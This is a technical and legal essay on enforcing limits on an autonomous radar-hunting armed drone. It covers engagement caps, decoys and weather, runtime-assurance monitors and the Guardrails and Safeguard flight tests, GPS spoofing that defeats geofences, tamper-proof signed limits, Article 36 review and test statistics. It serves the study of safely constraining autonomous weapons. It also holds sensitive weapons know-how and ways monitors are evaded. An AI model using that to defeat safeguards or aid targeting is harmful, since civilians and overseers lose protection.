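### Capping the number of engagements

If a drone mistakes one of five milk tankers for a radar, it may go on to attack the other four, because nobody is watching who could notice the mistake after the first strike. A cap on engagements limits how many targets the drone can attack in error.

If the drone carries six missiles and uses them all over the rectangle with 500 other vehicles, about three will hit the wrong target. A cap of one strike limits it to one mistake, though that strike still has about an even chance of being wrong. In the rectangle with 50 other vehicles, the same cap reduces the chance of hitting any wrong vehicle from 39% to about 8%, assuming that alarms come in random order. However, the cap also means that at least four of the five radars survive the mission.

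The cap should also reflect how many radars the planners expect to find. Each successful strike removes a radar but leaves the civilian vehicles, so later alarms are less reliable. With 5 radars and 50 other vehicles, about 90% of alarms are correct. Once four radars are destroyed, a fresh search would produce on average 0.95 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones, so only about 66% would be correct. If intelligence reports two radars, a cap of two prevents the drone from firing its remaining missiles at whatever looks most like a third radar.

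These figures support the ICRC, Nigeria and Norway, which argued against Denmark in September that the draft should mention the number of engagements. Limits on area and duration don't restrict that number enough, because a drone with six missiles could fire all of them within the permitted area in a few minutes. Nigeria called the number of engagements a "concrete and important operational safeguard". Norway suggested requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes. For a drone out of contact, that number would be a fixed maximum, since nobody could authorise more.

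Programmers would still need to define an engagement. If they follow the ICRC, which counts several simultaneous strikes on one object as a single attack, two missiles fired together at one radar count as one engagement. The count is less clear if both miss and the drone returns ten minutes later, when a family may have stopped beside the radar. Counting the second attempt separately is more cautious, and it stops a drone that has misidentified a milk tanker as a target from firing all its missiles at it.

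### Weather, camouflage and decoys

Detection and false-alarm rates measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC argued that users must understand whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures could affect the sensors. It compared this to knowing whether a guided bomb relies on satellite signals, which an enemy can fake, or on a laser, which smoke can block. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep a requirement for testing in realistic and variable environments.

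An enemy will also try to change the conditions. Several of the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 were Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood craft that Russia often launches alongside armed drones to distract air defences. Some of these decoys reportedly carry a small reflector that gives them the radar profile of a larger aircraft. An enemy could similarly imitate the profile of a ground radar with a transmitter on a trailer.

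The table below applies the earlier formula to some invented conditions. Each case starts from 5 radars, 95% detection and 1% false alarms.

| Conditions | What changes | Alarms that are right, with 500 other vehicles | With 50 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Nothing | 49% | 90% |
| Bad weather | Detection falls to 70%, false alarms rise to 3% | 19% | 70% |
| Camouflaged radars | Detection falls by half | 32% | 83% |
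| Ten decoys | Each has an 80% chance of raising an alarm | 27% | 36% |

When camouflage hides some of the real radars, civilian vehicles make up a larger share of the drone's alarms, even though the number of false alarms from them stays the same. Planners can reduce the effects of camouflage and bad weather somewhat by choosing an area with fewer civilian vehicles. This helps much less against decoys, since the enemy can put those wherever the drone is likely to search.

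A strike on a decoy in an empty field mostly wastes a missile. If the enemy puts the decoy beside an inhabited house, the strike may kill the people inside for almost no military gain. Strikes on decoys also use up the engagements that the cap allows. With 50 other vehicles and ten decoys, the drone would raise about 13 alarms, fewer than five of them for real radars. Raising the cap to 13 would let the drone still reach most of the radars, but it could then also attack every civilian vehicle it mistook for a radar.

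## Making the drone obey the limits

Even if a planner enters a sensible boundary, timeout and target class before launch, the drone's software might still steer it across the boundary or fire after the deadline. The software that plans the search and picks out radars is complicated, and if part of it is a neural network, engineers may be unable to predict what it will command in a situation they haven't tested. Testing alone won't show that the drone will always obey its limits. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, note that verifying an autonomous controller by traditional methods may take hundreds of billions of hours of tests.

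In runtime assurance, a simple monitor checks each command from the drone's complex main controller and switches to a backup manoeuvre if the command could break a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the monitor does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor and the backup once, then rewrite the main controller without verifying them again.

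Fighter jets already carry a system of this kind, with the pilot as the "complex controller". In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive. An instructor in another aircraft told the student three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

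An F-16 pilot can switch Auto GCAS off, and the system does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Both rules make sense when a conscious pilot is usually at the controls. Nobody can take over a drone that is out of contact, so its designers need to prevent it from attacking if the monitor fails.

### Inside the fence but too late to turn

A monitor that only compared the drone's position with the fence would act too late. A drone 50 m inside the eastern edge and flying east at 40 m/s is obeying the fence, but it will cross it in just over a second, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop or turn on the spot. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time to avoid it.

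Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) stress in a simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, that an aircraft also has to roll before it can turn. The monitor can command a roll immediately, but the drone's path bends only once its wings have tilted. The direction of the turn matters too, because a drone flying parallel to the fence needs no room to turn away from it but the full width of a turning circle to turn towards it.

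### Predicting the backup manoeuvre

Let x stand for the drone's whole state, meaning its position, height, heading, bank angle and speed. (Earlier, x was the place of a strike.) A safety function, h(x), expresses the limit as a number. For the fence around the rectangle, it can be the distance in metres to the nearest edge, counted as negative if the drone is outside. The drone obeys the fence as long as:

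h(x) ≥ 0

If the drone must also stay above a floor and below a ceiling, engineers can define h(x) as the smallest of the distances to each limit. Then h(x) becomes negative if the drone breaks any one of them.

The monitor also needs a backup safe set, which is a set of states from which the drone can certainly stay inside the fence for as long as its fuel lasts. A quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so the natural choice is a circle that lies wholly inside the fence. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) uses such circles in a simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft near a geofence. A second function, h_b(x), is zero or positive when the drone is in the backup safe set and negative when it isn't.

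Engineers can easily show that a circle in the middle of the rectangle is safe, but a drone confined to that circle would search very little ground. The monitor lets it go further by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre:

1. It starts from the drone's present state, x.
2. It predicts the next L seconds of flight if the backup began now. L might be 30, and x(s) is the predicted state after s seconds.
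3. It finds the smallest value of h along that path, which shows how close the drone would come to the fence or how far it would go beyond it.
4. It checks h_b at the end of the path, to see whether the drone would have reached a safe circle.

The result is the smaller of the values from the last two steps:

h_I(x) = min{ the smallest h(x(s)) for s between 0 and L, h_b(x(L)) }

The implicit safe set contains every state for which h_I(x) is zero or more. It is called "implicit" because the computer tests one state at a time by running the simulation, so nobody has to work out the set's shape in advance.

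In still air, a drone that could bank instantly to 45° would need 163 m to stop moving towards a fence straight ahead. If it is 300 m from the eastern edge, the simulated turn brings it to within 137 m of the edge, so h_I is 137. If it is 100 m away, the simulated turn takes it 63 m over the edge, so h_I is −63, even though h is still 100 and the drone has broken no rule. A monitor has to start the backup before h_I falls below zero.

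The calculation can run on a small computer. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) ran a version of it on a 10-gram microcontroller aboard a racing drone flying at more than 100 km/h, in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*.

### Switching and blending

The simplest monitor switches completely from the main controller to the backup. If it switches back as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may steer the drone straight at the fence again, and the drone will jerk back and forth. A latched monitor avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the drone meets some further condition, such as reaching the middle of the area.

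Other designs blend the two commands, so that the backup gains influence gradually:

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b

Here k_d is the command the main controller proposes, k_b is the command the backup would give, and k is the command the drone carries out. The blending weight λ (lambda) ranges from 0, where the drone follows only the main controller, to 1, where it follows only the backup.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight λ to e^(−βh_I) while h_I is positive, and to 1 once h_I reaches zero. The constant β determines how near the drone can get before the backup has much effect. With β at 0.01 per metre, λ is 0.05 when h_I is 300 m and 0.37 when it is 100 m.

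Suppose the main controller commands a 30° bank towards the fence and the backup commands a 45° bank away from it. The blended command is a bank of about 2° towards the fence when h_I is 100 m, about 16° away at 50 m, and the full 45° away at zero.

Unlike the penalties described earlier, blending still gives a hard limit. At the edge of the implicit safe set, it multiplies the main controller's command by zero, so the drone turns away however heavily the mission logic is weighted towards crossing.

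Blending works only for steering. A missile launch cannot be partial, so the monitor must either allow it or block it. A sensible design keeps the firing circuit disconnected unless the monitor connects it, so the drone cannot fire if the monitor crashes or loses power.

### The margin along the fence

Planners need to know before launch how much ground the turn will cost them, and they can estimate it as a fixed margin inside the fence. The radius of a level turn is:

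r = v² / (g tan b)

where v is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and b is the bank angle. At 40 m/s and 45° of bank, this gives 1,600 / 9.81, or 163 m.

The worst case for the invented drone is to fly straight at the fence with the wind behind it. With a 15 m/s wind, it approaches at 55 m/s. The margin has three parts:

- Delay takes up 165 m, assuming 3 seconds for the monitor to get a position, react and roll the drone into its turn.
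- The turn takes up 271 m. In still air the drone would stop approaching the fence after turning through 90°, but the wind would still be pushing it sideways over the line. It has to turn through 112°, at which point its own speed away from the fence cancels the wind. This takes 8 seconds, during which it covers 151 m through its own flight and drifts another 120 m.
- Position error takes up 15 m, in case the drone is closer to the fence than its instruments indicate.

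The total is about 450 m. Taking that off every side of the 20 km by 10 km rectangle leaves 19.1 km by 9.1 km, or 87% of the area. A square 2 km on each side would shrink to 1.1 km by 1.1 km, or 30% of its area. If a planner draws a small area to protect civilians, this drone may therefore be able to search little of it, and the mission may need a slower aircraft or one that can hover.

The margin also applies around the town in the middle of the rectangle. The keep-out zone already extends 400 m beyond the houses to allow for falling wreckage, and the drone has to begin its turn another 450 m out. Together with the margin along the outer fence, this reduces the area the drone can fly over from about 192 km² to 161 km². The engagement area need not shrink as much, because a missile can reach targets that the drone stays away from. This doesn't apply to a loitering munition, which has to fly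 into its target.

Smaller margins would recover some of this ground. If the planner knows that the wind will blow steadily from the north, only the southern edge needs the full 450 m. The eastern and western edges need about 300 m and the northern edge about 170 m, which raises the usable share of the small square from 30% to 48%. But a change in the wind would leave some of these margins too small. Banking at 60° would cut the worst-case margin to about 340 m, but the wings would have to carry twice the drone's weight instead of 1.4 times.

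Once the drone has turned away from the fence, the backup has to correct for the wind, either by holding a circle over a fixed point on the ground or by first flying back towards the middle. If the drone kept the same bank and circled, a 15 m/s wind would carry it 384 m during each circle of about 26 seconds, and it would soon cross the fence.

### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues tested their Guardrails system on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. They flew it from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in 2026. They believe these flights were the first use of this type of control on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

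The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot acted as the main controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup was a level 180° turn, to the left or right, whichever was shorter.

In one test the pilot flew straight at a geofence. Guardrails gradually took over and banked the jet until it was flying alongside the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but the jet stayed parallel to the fence. In another test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. Later tests combined the fence, the altitude limits and a cap on load factor (the force on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of gravity). One of these lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to break the limits.

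Every geofence and altitude limit held, but the load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The researchers had capped the load factor that Guardrails could command, assuming that the jet would follow the command smoothly. Its real controls were more complicated and overshot, so keeping every command within the limit did not keep the jet within it. The researchers could have left a larger margin or had the monitor predict the load factor as it does the jet's position.

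The flights had two other problems. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also intervened rather far from the altitude floor. Giving the backup more weight near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team had prioritized leaving the pilot some control. A drone out of contact has no pilot, so its designers could give the backup that extra weight.

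The paper presents Guardrails as suitable for supervising AI pilots, but no AI pilot flew in these tests. This may matter less than it first appears, because the mathematical guarantee covers any command the main controller might give, and a human trying to break through a fence is already a demanding test. Still, software can change its commands far faster than a human pilot can, and it might produce combinations of commands that no test pilot would try.

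Guardrails left wind out of the model it used to predict the jet's path, which is a bigger gap for a small drone. A 15 m/s wind is more than a third of the invented drone's airspeed. If the drone's monitor also ignored wind, it would calculate a margin of about 300 m and start the turn at that distance from the fence. In the worst case the drone needs 450 m, so it would cross the fence by about 150 m even with the monitor working as designed. The tests also used a single straight line as the fence. A drone can avoid one line by turning round, but inside a closed rectangle it will eventually reach the opposite side.

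Two papers address the modelling problem. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) shows how to keep the guarantee when an unknown disturbance pushes the vehicle off its predicted path, provided that engineers can bound how far. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) deals with unknown properties of the vehicle itself, such as its mass or damping. The software estimates these during operation, calculates how wrong the estimates could be, and tightens the limit to match. The limit loosens somewhat as the estimates improve. Both methods require knowing the largest possible error beforehand, so the guarantee of a monitor designed for winds of up to 15 m/s does not hold in a 20 m/s gust.

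In April 2026 the Air Force returned to the subject with Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which describes two test programmes that ran side by side on the same aircraft. In one, an AI agent steered the jet towards an airborne target using live infrared data, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. The other included tests of "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits their users had set. These rules are closer to what a drone out of contact would need, but the Air Force's account gives no results for them, including whether they ever overrode the AI agent.

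### What a simple monitor can check

Runtime assurance works best when the monitor is much simpler than the software it supervises. Some of the invented drone's limits require a much more complex monitor than others.

| Limit | What the monitor has to know | What it needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mission timeout | How much time has passed | A counter |
| Number of engagements | How many launches there have been | A counter |
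| Flight boundary | Where the drone is and how it is moving | Navigation instruments and a short simulation |
| Engagement area | Where the target is | The same instruments, plus the direction and distance of the target |
| Target class | What the target is | Sensors and software that can recognise objects |

The engagement area is harder to enforce than the flight boundary because it applies to the target's position. If the drone misjudges the direction of a radar 5 km away by 1°, its estimate of the radar's position will be off by 87 m, even if it knows its own position perfectly. An error in distance adds to this. The monitor should block the strike unless every plausible position of the radar is inside the engagement area.

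A monitor can enforce a limit on area by checking the drone's position, but to enforce a limit on target class, such as radars only, it must be able to recognise a radar. It then depends on the same kind of fallible perception it was meant to check. If engineers give the monitor its own large neural network, they have two systems they cannot fully verify.

A second recogniser can still help if it makes different mistakes. In the rectangle with 500 ordinary vehicles, the drone raised about five false alarms. A second recogniser that wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary vehicles would let through an average of 0.25 of those alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to the first recogniser's. If it used the same camera and had learned from the same pictures, it might let through all five. Designers have more reason to expect different mistakes if the second recogniser uses a different type of sensor,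 such as a radio receiver alongside a camera.

Some target checks are simple enough for a monitor to run, such as comparing a signal's frequency with a stored list or blocking an attack on anything that stops transmitting. These checks enforce the target profile, but they cannot correct a profile that is too broad.

### Safeguard

NASA built one of the more thorough enforcement systems for civilian drones. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes the system, a unit called Safeguard that drone operators can add to an existing aircraft. Ordinary geofences usually run on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so a crash that disables the autopilot may disable the fence too. To avoid this, Safeguard works independently of the autopilot. It can cut the power to the motors or release a parachute.

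Safeguard uses three boundaries. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it, set back by the greatest distance the drone could travel after Safeguard ended the flight. The warning boundary is further in and gives the autopilot a chance to turn back by itself. The warning and terminate boundaries move as the drone changes speed, for the same reason that the invented drone needs a margin.

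Safeguard uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside a boundary. The first, ray casting, draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how often it crosses the boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside. The second counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. The team verified the software by mathematical proof, which revealed awkward shapes that ordinary tests could have missed.

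Researchers tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. They first left it disconnected from the controls and flew the drone over the boundary repeatedly. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. They then connected it and sent the drone at 8 m/s along a street towards a forbidden junction. The warning made the drone back away, but the drone then resumed its flight plan and had to back away twice more. A latched monitor would have prevented this. In a final test, they simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone ignored the warning, and Safeguard forced it to land before it reached the junction.

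These were short, slow flights, and the authors listed wind among the unsolved problems. NASA later combined the unit with autonomous navigation in a demonstration described in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020).

Ending the flight is also much easier with a multi-rotor drone, which drops almost at once if it loses power. A fixed-wing drone that glides 10 m for every metre of height it loses could travel 5 km from a height of 500 m, so cutting its engine near the fence would not keep it inside. It would need a parachute or a way to force a steep descent, and its warhead would come down with it.

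Even for civilian drones, forcing a crash can be the safer choice. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) proposes a mechanism for stopping runaway drones, whose software keeps them flying when nobody can control them. It cuts off part of each propeller, so that the drone has to come down before it gets far. Designers of an armed drone would want to make the warhead safe before forcing the drone down.

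### When the drone has the wrong position

All of these fences depend on an accurate position, which most drones get from satellite navigation. An enemy can jam the signal, which leaves the drone without a satellite position, or falsify it, which gives the drone a wrong one. Falsification is the greater danger to a geofence. If a false signal places the drone in the middle of the rectangle, h(x) is well above zero and the monitor does not intervene, even if the drone is actually over a town 30 km away.

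In May 2026 a drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, and a Ukrainian official said Russia was diverting Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states by feeding them false positions (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). In October Ukraine apologised after a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car, and suggested that Russian electronic warfare might again be to blame (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*). At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

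Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia for these incidents, but Russian drones go astray as well. NATO jets shot down a Russian Gerbera over Lithuania in September, and Lithuania's president said Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently knocked it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026).

The remedy is a second source of position that doesn't fail in the same way. Safeguard's designers used a network of small radio transmitters on the ground, which is practical at a test site but not over enemy territory. A military drone could instead compare camera images with stored images of the ground. It could also work out its position from its own motion, using inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, but their errors build up over time.

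If the drone loses its satellite signal, it has to estimate its position from its speed, its heading and a guess at the wind. If that guess could be wrong by 2 m/s, the possible position error grows by 120 m every minute, and the monitor should widen the margin to match. After ten minutes, the margin is about 1,650 m and only 56% of the rectangle is still usable. After about 38 minutes, the drone could not be sure of staying inside the fence even if its estimated position was the exact centre. If it lost the signal on entering the rectangle, it would therefore have to leave well before its 45 minutes were up.

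An independent source also helps expose a false signal. If the satellite receiver shows the drone moving 2 km in ten seconds, the reading is wrong, because the drone can cover only 550 m in that time even with the wind behind it. A gradual shift is harder to detect because it can look like an error in the estimated wind. The monitor can rule out a false position only if it differs from the monitor's other estimates by more than their possible error.

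When the sources disagree, the monitor should block strikes first, because it can do that without knowing the drone's position. Getting the drone home is harder, because the backup manoeuvre may rely on the same faulty data as the rest of the system and make matters worse. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, without the hardware and software tests built into Auto GCAS, a failed navigation sensor could lead it to roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. A drone could fall back on flying a compass heading for a fixed time, which would bring it roughly towards friendly territory without a satellite signal.

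If the drone stops attacking whenever its position is uncertain, an enemy can protect a radar by interfering with the signal nearby. Commanders may then be tempted to let the drone keep attacking when its position is less certain. They could justify that over a wide, empty desert, where an error of 1 km would make little difference, but not along an edge with friendly troops on the other side.

### Who can change the limits

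A geofence can also fail because somebody removes it. The drone manufacturer DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. In the system Vagal and colleagues describe, an operator lost control of a drone that entered a no-fly zone, and the drone landed. A drone already inside a zone could not take off.

DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its American no-fly zones would become "enhanced warning zones", after similar changes in Europe that began in 2024. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that the app now warns users about places such as airports and nuclear power plants but no longer stops them from flying there. DJI argued that the operator is responsible for the flight, and that aviation authorities now have their own maps and better ways to identify drones. In a statement carried by Newsshooter, it also said the system had "always been an educational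 – not an enforcement – tool", which is hard to reconcile with forced landings.

DJI's change from barriers to warnings may be reasonable for a hobbyist who can read the warning and turn back, but on a drone out of contact, a warning would reach nobody. The change took effect when users connected the app to the internet and clicked "Update". The drones could still obey a fence, but DJI, which controlled the software, had decided not to impose one.

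The limits on an armed drone need better protection than that, from its own software as well as from people. Designers could combine several measures:

- Store the limits on the monitor's own processor, in memory that the main controller can read but cannot alter.
- Attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone changes the file. The monitor would refuse to permit any strike if the signature didn't match.
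- Include the mission number and an expiry time in the signed file. Otherwise the drone might accept last week's limits, which would still have a valid signature.
- Before launch, read the limits back from the drone and draw them on a map, so that the people who approved them can compare the two.

Together these measures would do much to stop the drone from changing its own limits, as the December 2025 United Nations draft recommended. The signed file could still include alternative areas that people approved before launch. If the drone shrinks its area in flight, the monitor can use simple geometry to check that the new area lies wholly inside the signed one.

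A signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. If the planner swapped two digits of a latitude, the monitor will hold the drone inside the wrong rectangle. Young and colleagues borrowed standards from commercial aviation for this reason. The standards cover whether boundary data is accurate, complete and up to date, as well as uncorrupted, and they require a record that lets an auditor trace each change to its source.

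## Testing the limits and reviewing them in law

A drone could obey all its limits and still be unlawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances".

States review their own weapons, and Article 36 doesn't specify which officials should do this or oblige a state to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding, both in coordination with its general counsel. As part of a separate approval at each stage, three top officials check, among other things, that lawyers have completed their review.

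Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough these reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

### Limits as conditions of approval

Because Article 36 requires reviewers to consider whether a weapon would be unlawful in "some or all circumstances", they can approve it with conditions. They might approve the radar-hunting drone with one version of its software, against one family of radars, over open country with few civilian vehicles, for at most an hour after the last human contact and for at most two engagements. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it wants in a treaty. It adds that states disagree about what existing law requires, so two careful reviewers in different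 countries could attach different conditions to the same drone.

The conditions also have to bind whoever uses the drone. The American directive requires commanders of US operations to use autonomous weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. If reviewers approved the drone for use in desert, a commander who sends it over a farming valley breaches the directive even if every strike is lawful.

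Approval doesn't make a particular attack lawful. Reviewers consider the weapon in its normal or expected circumstances of use, perhaps years before anybody launches it. They must reject a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A commander can still use an approved weapon indiscriminately, for instance by launching the drone on market day, when it is likely to mistake a lorry for a radar.

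Reviewers can't judge proportionality for the commander either. In an ICRC example similar to the invented mission, loitering weapons attack radars as part of a coordinated attack on an air-defence system. The attacker may then weigh the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, so the value of destroying one radar depends on a plan the reviewers have never seen.

The commander can't repeat the reviewers' work. Nobody can measure, ten minutes before launch, how often the drone mistakes a milk tanker for a radar in haze. The approval should therefore give detection and false-alarm rates for each set of conditions, not just a statement that the drone is approved, so that the commander can combine those rates with the latest count of vehicles.

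American policy allows this division of labour. Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons* reprints a Congressional Research Service primer on the directive's requirement of human judgment over the use of force. According to the primer, people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it manually. Reviewers and commanders can make many of those decisions by setting limits, although the directive requires "appropriate" judgment, and the US government deliberately keeps that word flexible.

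### When a change needs a new review

The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again if they modify it in a way that changes its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, that includes any change in how it selects or engages targets, even if the change comes from machine learning rather than rewritten code.

The American directive has two thresholds. It requires a legal review of an intended "modification" without specifying how large the modification must be. A new senior approval is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. For the invented drone, the rules might work out like this:

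| Change | Is a new review likely? |
|---|---|
| The commander cuts the timeout from 45 minutes to 30 | No, if the approval sets only a maximum |
| Programmers add a second radar model to the permitted class | Yes, because the drone will select different objects |
| Engineers retrain the recogniser on more pictures of the same radar | Yes in the ICRC's view, if this changes what the drone selects. A new American senior approval depends on the size of the change |
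| The army wants to use the drone over farmland as well as desert | Yes, if the approval covered only desert |
| The enemy starts using decoys | Unclear, because nobody has modified the drone |

The directive only partly covers the last case. It lists new countermeasures as a reason for another senior approval, but only for modified versions of a weapon. It separately requires the armed services to watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. A cautious reviewer would let the approval lapse if decoys appear, because the measured false-alarm rate would no longer apply to the drone's surroundings.

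Tightening a limit usually needs no new review, but it can cause technical problems. If a planner narrows the search area to a corridor 900 m wide, the 450 m turning margins on each side meet in the middle and leave the drone nowhere to fly. Reviewers should therefore approve a minimum size for the area as well as a maximum.

Changing the target limit can move a weapon into a different legal category. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks only a "specific target group" chosen by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks, is semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior approval. Just Security describes a case in which reconnaissance finds a tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time a drone swarm arrives 20 minutes later. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. An army could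 avoid the question by requiring the swarm to turn back if it doesn't find the formation intact.

Frequent software updates make testing and legal review harder. The directive requires tests showing that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software on new data, partly so that they can correct unwanted behaviour. After later changes, tests must also show that critical safety features still work. If the enemy alters its radar signals every week, the army may want weekly updates, and lawyers can't repeat the full review each time. They could approve a procedure in advance that lets engineers add signals from a verified military radar, provided that the drone repeats a fixed set of tests. Lawyers would still review any change outside that procedure.

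In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals. The directive repeats the requirement for a legal review outside the provisions that the waiver covers, so lawyers should still be involved.

These rules may change often, because the Pentagon must now review its directive every year. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress passed that provision, the Pentagon could no longer remove the process by reissuing its directive.

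### How limits shrink the testing

A drone that has to work over four terrains, in five kinds of weather, against six variants of the target radar and at three levels of jamming would face 4 × 5 × 6 × 3, or 360, combinations of conditions. If reviewers approve it only for desert, in clear or hazy weather, against one radar variant, with light jamming or none, four combinations remain.

Testers then have to decide how many trials each combination needs. If the drone fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is:

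(1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or just under 5%. A drone that fails more often is even less likely to manage it. So if the testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. (A convenient approximation is that n trials without a failure put the rate below 3/n.)

At 300 trials per combination, the broad approval requires 108,000 trials and the narrow one 1,200. A team that completes eight trials a day would need 37 years for the first and five months for the second.

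Limits reduce testing by less than that gap suggests, because sensible testers wouldn't run all 108,000 trials. They could choose combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once, such as forest with fog or fog with heavy jamming. That takes about 30 combinations, or 9,000 trials, but it would miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. Simulation could cover many more combinations, as long as the simulated sensors fail in the same ways as the real ones.

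A separate monitor also reduces the testing somewhat. The timeout relies on a clock, which works the same whichever radar the drone is tracking, so engineers can test it without repeating every terrain and target. The fence needs tests in wind and jamming, but its performance shouldn't depend on the target variant. Most of the trials test target recognition, which depends on all four factors.

The narrow approval reduces the testing only if the drone stays within the approved conditions. The fence keeps it over desert, but the weather could change during the flight, and the enemy chooses how hard to jam and which radar variants to bring. The drone therefore has to detect when conditions fall outside its approval and stop attacking, and engineers must also test this. Another 300 trials for worsening weather and 300 for heavy jamming would raise the total to 1,800, which is still far below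 108,000.

### What the trial numbers assume

The calculation assumes above all that tests resemble use. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another while a monitor enforced a geofence. They limited the test to daylight, clear weather, a fixed band of altitudes and airspace with no other traffic nearby except a photography aircraft. A human pilot would be on board to take over. These are reasonable limits for a first test, and the researchers acknowledged that an operational system would need much more analysis. Engineers who flew 300 such tests without a failure would still know very little about how a drone would fly alone at night in haze.

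Each trial also has to supply new evidence. If testers fly ten trials a day past the same parked lorry in the same light, each day's trials may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, 300 such trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Testers should vary the vehicles, times of day and approach directions within each combination.

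Testers should also set the rules for passing before they start. If a drone fails once in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. The testers might then continue to roughly 470 trials and pass the drone if it doesn't fail again. But if they always allow this second chance, a drone that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If engineers change the software after the failure, the count should go back to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

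With 360 combinations, the tests would also miss some problems by chance. If the drone failed exactly 1% of the time in every combination, about 18 combinations would still show no failures in 300 trials. With four combinations, the expected number would be 0.2.

Spreading 300 trials at random over all 360 combinations would be much cheaper, but would measure only the drone's average performance. If the drone always failed in one combination, there would be a 43% chance that the trials never included it. The result might be acceptable if the drone also met conditions at random in war, but a commander could easily send it into that one combination every day for a month.

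Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If a failure means a strike outside the limits, a drone that fails on 1% of missions has a 26% chance of at least one such strike in 30 missions. The requirement for target recognition is much stricter. When the rectangle contained 500 ordinary vehicles, the drone had to mistake fewer than about one in 10,000 of them for a radar for 99% of its alarms to be right. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent encounters with ordinary vehicles and no false alarm. Testers could record many encounters on one flight, but seeing the same 500 vehicles 60 times would not count as 30,000 independent encounters.

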